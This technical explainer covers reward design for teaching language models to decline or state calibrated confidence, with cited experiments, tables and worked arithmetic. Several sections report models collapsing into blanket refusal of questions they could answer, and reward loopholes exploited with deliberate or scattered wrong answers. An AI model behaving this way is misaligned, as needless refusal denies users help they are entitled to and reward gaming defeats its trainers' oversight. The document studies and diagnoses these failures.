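The threshold is 25% if declining earns −0.5, 50% if it earns 0, and 75% if it earns 0.5. This reward teaches a model to decline below the threshold, provided it can tell which side of the threshold an answer falls on.

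Training with a proper scoring rule teaches a model to report its true confidence. The best known such rule is the Brier score, a penalty of (q − o)², where q is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%. The model answers every question, and the developer later sets the minimum confidence for showing an answer to users.

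Used alone, the Brier score has a loophole, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = o − (q − o)²

A model that states its true confidence p then earns p² on average, so answers more likely to be right earn more, and a deliberate error earns 0. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, could not replace the Brier score here because its penalty has no upper limit. An honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn less than 0 on average, so a deliberate error would earn more.

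Even with the Brier score, a model that is almost always wrong gains little from improving, since raising its accuracy from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003 to its reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends weighting correctness more heavily than the Brier penalty.

### How penalties lead to blanket refusal

Suppose a model is right on 20% of its training questions and gets 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If it cannot tell which of its answers are right, it averages 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 points per question by answering everything and 0 by declining everything. If it can pick out the quarter of questions on which it is 80% right, it averages 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.15 points per question by answering only those and declining the rest.

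A model with some discernment may still score higher by refusing every question. If it can only narrow its right answers down to half of the questions, and is right on 40% of those, answering that half scores −0.10, which is worse than blanket refusal. The penalty changes how confident the model must be before answering is worthwhile, but the model has to get the ability to pick out its right answers from something other than the penalty.

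In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for declining. On maths problems, Qwen3 8B, which was right about 75% of the time to begin with, hardly ever declined. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 19% of the time, and when declining earned 0.5 or more, the share of problems it declined rose to nearly 100% during training.

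The table shows how the Llama models did on MATH500, one of the five maths tests. The answer rates follow from the published scores, and the last column applies the random-refusal test from the previous section.

| Reward for declining | Answered | Right, of all questions | Right after random refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 46% | |
| 0.2 | 69% | 28% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 16% | 13% |
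| 0.8 | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| UCPO (variable) | 74% | 45% | 34% |

The fixed rewards made the model more cautious but hardly more selective than chance. UCPO, the researchers' own method, kept nearly all the right answers while declining a quarter of the questions. It samples eight responses to each question and scales the reward for declining by a factor that depends on the shares that are right (R), wrong (W) and declined (D):

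factor = W ÷ (W + D) × (1 − D) − R ÷ (R + W) × D

With two right answers, five wrong ones and one refusal, the factor is +0.69, which encourages refusing. With two right answers, one wrong one and five refusals, it is −0.35, which discourages refusing. This keeps refusals from becoming too common, but the developer no longer sets the threshold directly. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, UCPO did worse than an outside filter on factual questions.

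A model can also stop answering when the reward ignores refusal. *Better Call Reward* describes a legal-reasoning model whose reward depended on surface features of the text and carried no penalty for failing to commit to an answer. On 320 yes-or-no questions, the share with a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.6% to 65.7%. That rise could easily be chance rather than better judgement, because the model got only 23 of 35 answers right and would have got about 19 right if it had refused at random.

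### Refusing questions the model can answer

Penalties for wrong answers can make a model refuse even questions it reliably gets right. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model's first word committed it to answering or refusing. The researchers then measured its probability of answering 500 other easy questions.

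In all three runs, the median probability that the model would answer an easy question fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run that removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. The losses on hard questions had evidently lowered the model's general tendency to answer, even when the questions were easy.

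The model did not recover because it learns only from the responses it produces, and a model that almost never answers rarely receives the higher reward for answering. If P is the probability of answering, the reward's effect on the tendency to answer is proportional to P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% but only about 0.001 when P is 0.1%.

Developers usually add a second term to the reward that penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that the same factor, P × (1 − P), multiplies both this term's pull back towards the original behaviour and the push from the rest of the reward, so the two fade together. Meanwhile the average reward climbs from a negative value to 0, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

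A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast in a single run. It refused almost everything for about 6,000 steps, then partly recovered, to an average probability of answering of 65%. Both models belong to the same family, and the researchers built the training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse. A developer can avoid those conditions by including enough questions the model answers correctly.

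### A three-level reward that improved selection

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used rewards of 1, 0 and −1 without causing a collapse. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They used GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

If a group contains one refusal and one wrong answer, a right-or-wrong reward scores both the same, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The three-level reward scores the refusal higher. When a group also contains right answers, they raise the average score, so training reinforces refusals less. During training, refusals became more common in groups without a right answer and less common in groups with one.

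The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG without access to documents, as percentages of all questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 | −4.4 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0 | −14.5 |
| Three-level reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 22.4 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward eliminated refusals, and wrong answers increased far more than right ones. If that model had refused 45% of the questions at random, it would have answered 23.5% of all the questions correctly. The model trained with the three-level reward answered 38.7% correctly. If its refusals were random, it would have to be able to answer 70% of the questions correctly, which is implausible given how many the other two models got right.

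Wei and colleagues also report that the model declined 84.5% of the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly. That figure is weak evidence of discernment, since a model that always declined would score 100%. The previous section explained that a good outside filter was just as good as the model at choosing which questions to decline.

### Why the answer rate may not follow the reward

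In theory, a developer can set how often a model answers by changing the reward for declining. Zhang and colleagues used TruthRL's method to retrain models on nine combinations of model and question set, with rewards for declining of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. These should set the confidence threshold for answering at 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of the nine combinations, the three answer rates were within five percentage points of each other. In the ninth, the rate moved in the wrong direction, with Llama 3.1 8B answering 38% of the questions when the reward was −0.5 and 46% when it was +0.5.

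They also tried five rewards for declining, between −1 and 0, on Qwen2.5 7B. At −1, where declining is as bad as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 its answer rate dropped abruptly, and raising the reward further made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues cite Che and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues for the same tendency, but those papers report something different. In the maths experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the answer rate ranged from 13% to 69% depending on the reward. Che and colleagues found a collapse into refusal and explain why a penalty can lose its effect. The direct evidence for clustering therefore comes from the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, and it applies only within a given combination of model and question set. Across the nine combinations, answer rates ranged from about 19% to 92%, so the models still answered more when the questions were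 easier.

Wei and colleagues had found a clearer response to the same three rewards. When Llama could consult documents on CRAG, it declined 15.4% of the questions at a reward of −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at +0.5. Their results imply that Llama would have correctly answered about 13% of the questions it declined at 0 but not at −0.5, and about 63% of those it declined at +0.5 but not at 0. With ideal thresholds, these figures would be 25% to 50% and 50% to 75%. The comparison is rough because each reward required a separate training run.

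The way GRPO scales rewards may explain the clustering. After subtracting the group's average, the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with one wrong answer and four refusals, the wrong answer's scaled score is −2 if declining earns 0. If declining earns −0.9, the gap between the two rewards is ten times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, so the scaled score is still −2. The difference disappears only when declining earns exactly −1, the same as a wrong answer. This would produce the abrupt drop that Zhang and colleagues observed, at least on questions the model never answers correctly.

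The same scaling can cancel a large penalty. Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, a group contains at most one, and that answer's scaled score depends only on whether it is right. The effective penalty is then always 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. A penalty of 4.5 should stop the model from answering unless it is at least 82% sure, but here it would encourage the model to answer when it is between 50% and 82% sure. A developer therefore has to measure the threshold after training rather than calculate it from the reward.

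### Training models to state their confidence

Rewards for stated confidence avoid this problem because the model never has to decide whether to answer. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer. The model had to write an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets, including maths and science questions.

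In the table, the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| | HotpotQA: right | AUC | Calibration error | Other sets: right | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, probability of its answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
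| Same model, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all. The Brier reward raised the AUC of stated confidence to 0.69 with almost no loss of accuracy. But the probabilities the ordinary model gave its own answers already had an AUC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, so on the training topic the new reward mainly taught the model to report information it already had. The other sets give better evidence of improved discernment, because stated confidence had an AUC of 0.68 there, compared with 0.60 for the ordinary model's probabilities.

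Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement. The error of 0.21 on other topics is still large, and a threshold chosen on HotpotQA would not work reliably on those topics.

Che and colleagues tried a similar reward on the mixture that had caused blanket refusal. They read the model's confidence from its internal activations instead of its words. In the smaller model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22.

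That last number can be compared with the Brier penalty of a model that has no discernment and always states its average accuracy as its confidence. This penalty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which at 69% accuracy is 0.21, slightly better than the trained model's 0.22. If the 69% and the 0.22 cover the same questions, the reward prevented the collapse, but the model showed no sign of telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model did modestly better than this baseline, with a penalty of 0.21 against 0.24, which is consistent with its AUC.

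### Labelling known and unknown questions

Another approach is to show the model which questions to decline. Before this training, the developer asks the model each question and checks its answers. Questions the model answers well count as known, and the developer trains it to answer them. The rest count as unknown, and the developer trains it to say "I don't know" or to mark its answers as unsure. R-Tuning is the best-known method of this kind.

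Whether a question is labeled unknown depends on how many answers the developer samples and how many must be right. Zhang and colleagues used one answer per question in their version of R-Tuning. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, a label based on one answer will be "unknown" 30% of the time. Among 100 such questions, the model would learn to decline about 30 that it usually gets right. A grader that rejects right answers because of their wording adds more of these false labels.

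Wei and colleagues went to the other extreme. They sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled it unknown only if all of them were wrong. This avoids most needless refusals but counts lucky guesses as knowledge. A question the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being labelled known. A better rule would label a question known only if the share of right answers met the intended threshold, such as at least 15 of 20 sampled answers for a threshold of 75%.

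Labels also go out of date as the model learns. When Wei and colleagues added their labels to the three-level reward, the average net score with documents fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the fact that the labels describe what the model knew before training. A reward based on the model's current answers doesn't have this problem.

Even careful labels can teach refusals that spread to other subjects. After R-Tuning on CRAG with the strict 256-answer rule, a model's accuracy on the school maths problems in GSM8K fell from 83.0% to 2.4%, and it declined 91.3% of them. The model trained with the three-level reward got 84.6% right and declined 2.7%. False labels are an unlikely cause, since the rule almost never labels a known question as unknown. The model seems to have learned to decline questions unlike those it had learned to answer.

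*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) proposes a table that shows such damage. It sorts test questions by whether the model answered them correctly before training, then records what the model does with them after training.

| Before training | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Declined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (known) | Knowledge kept | Knowledge lost | Needless refusal |
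| Wrong (unknown) | Not counted | Remaining error | Proper refusal |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for answering known questions and one for declining unknown ones. A model that always answers or always declines scores 0. But the table has no cell for questions the model learns to answer during training, so a tester should add one.

An and Xu's own reward depends on agreement among answers. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure", and a program groups answers with the same meaning. The model earns a point for marking an answer "sure" if at least five answers agree, or "unsure" if fewer do, and it earns further points for being right. Without the reward for being right, the model abstained on almost every question, because it could still earn the first point by giving scattered wrong answers and marking them "unsure".

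They trained Llama 3 8B on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested it on three other sets as well. Each cell gives the percentage right, with the combined score in brackets.

| | Pararel (training topic) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| R-Tuning | 40.5 (79.0) | 26.3 (49.5) | 10.8 (43.5) | 14.6 (39.5) |
| Agreement reward | 59.4 (74.3) | 61.7 (70.8) | 21.7 (61.3) | 52.4 (62.3) |

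R-Tuning has the higher combined score on the training topic. On the other sets, it lost most of the model's right answers. The agreement reward kept far more of them, but it still withheld or lost many on Natural Questions. Agreement is also an unreliable guide to truth on popular misconceptions, where all ten answers may repeat the same myth and marking them "sure" would still earn the confidence point.

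### How models commit to an answer or abstain

Training can only use information that reaches the decision to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced that decision through ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using answerable and unanswerable questions from three benchmarks. Just before the model wrote its first word, they compared its scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

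To find which components determine whether a model answers or abstains, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions, first while pushing all the gates open and then while pushing them all closed. The components whose gates resisted this pressure mattered to the decision, and they made up 5.2% of all components in the median model. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that promoted abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the accumulated push towards answering.

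Next, the researchers amplified each group of components, and separately trained a small classifier on the signals from all of them. The values of d′ and c below are approximate because they are calculated from average rates. A positive c means a tendency to abstain.

| | Answers answerable questions | Answers unanswerable questions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models | 68% | 30% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
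| Answer-promoting components amplified | 79% | 42% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 59% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| Classifier on the components' signals | 87% | about 25% | 1.8 | −0.2 |

Amplifying either group moved the threshold but barely changed discernment. The classifier reduced needless refusals from 32.0% to 12.7% and also made fewer errors on unanswerable questions. It needed no new facts, so the models already contained information that their answers did not reflect.

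This suggests that retraining should connect that information to the decision. A reward that merely strengthened the late push towards abstention would probably have the same effect as amplifying it. Nguyen and colleagues did not retrain the models, so this is an inference. They also studied only unanswerable questions, and the signals may be less informative about wrong answers to ordinary questions. On two unfamiliar benchmarks, the classifier's average accuracy gain was smaller, at 6.9 points. One was SelfAware, where wording alone largely distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions.

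### A before-and-after check

To find out what training changed, a tester should give the model the same balanced set of true and false claims before and after training, using the same prompt and grader. The following example compares two hypothetical training methods.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| After method X | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.3 |
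| After method Y | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Both methods raise the score on false claims from 60% to 80%. The scores on true claims show that X only made the model more skeptical, while Y made it more discerning. With 100 claims of each kind, the margin of error on the change in d′ is about ±0.55, so Y's gain of 0.6 would barely exceed it.

For open questions, the tester should compare the three measures from the previous section before and after training: accuracy when the model answers everything, the AUC of its confidence and its usual answer rate. If only the answer rate has changed, training has moved the threshold.

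The claims used to compute the training reward also have to include enough true ones. Suppose 90% of the claims are false, and the model earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. Answering "false" every time then earns 0.8 per claim on average. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the same strategy averages 0. The true and false claims also need to match in topic and wording, as they do in a good test set.

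The last part of the check uses topics absent from training, again with both kinds of claim and with answerable and unanswerable questions. A test on Pararel alone would have missed the damage R-Tuning did on other subjects.
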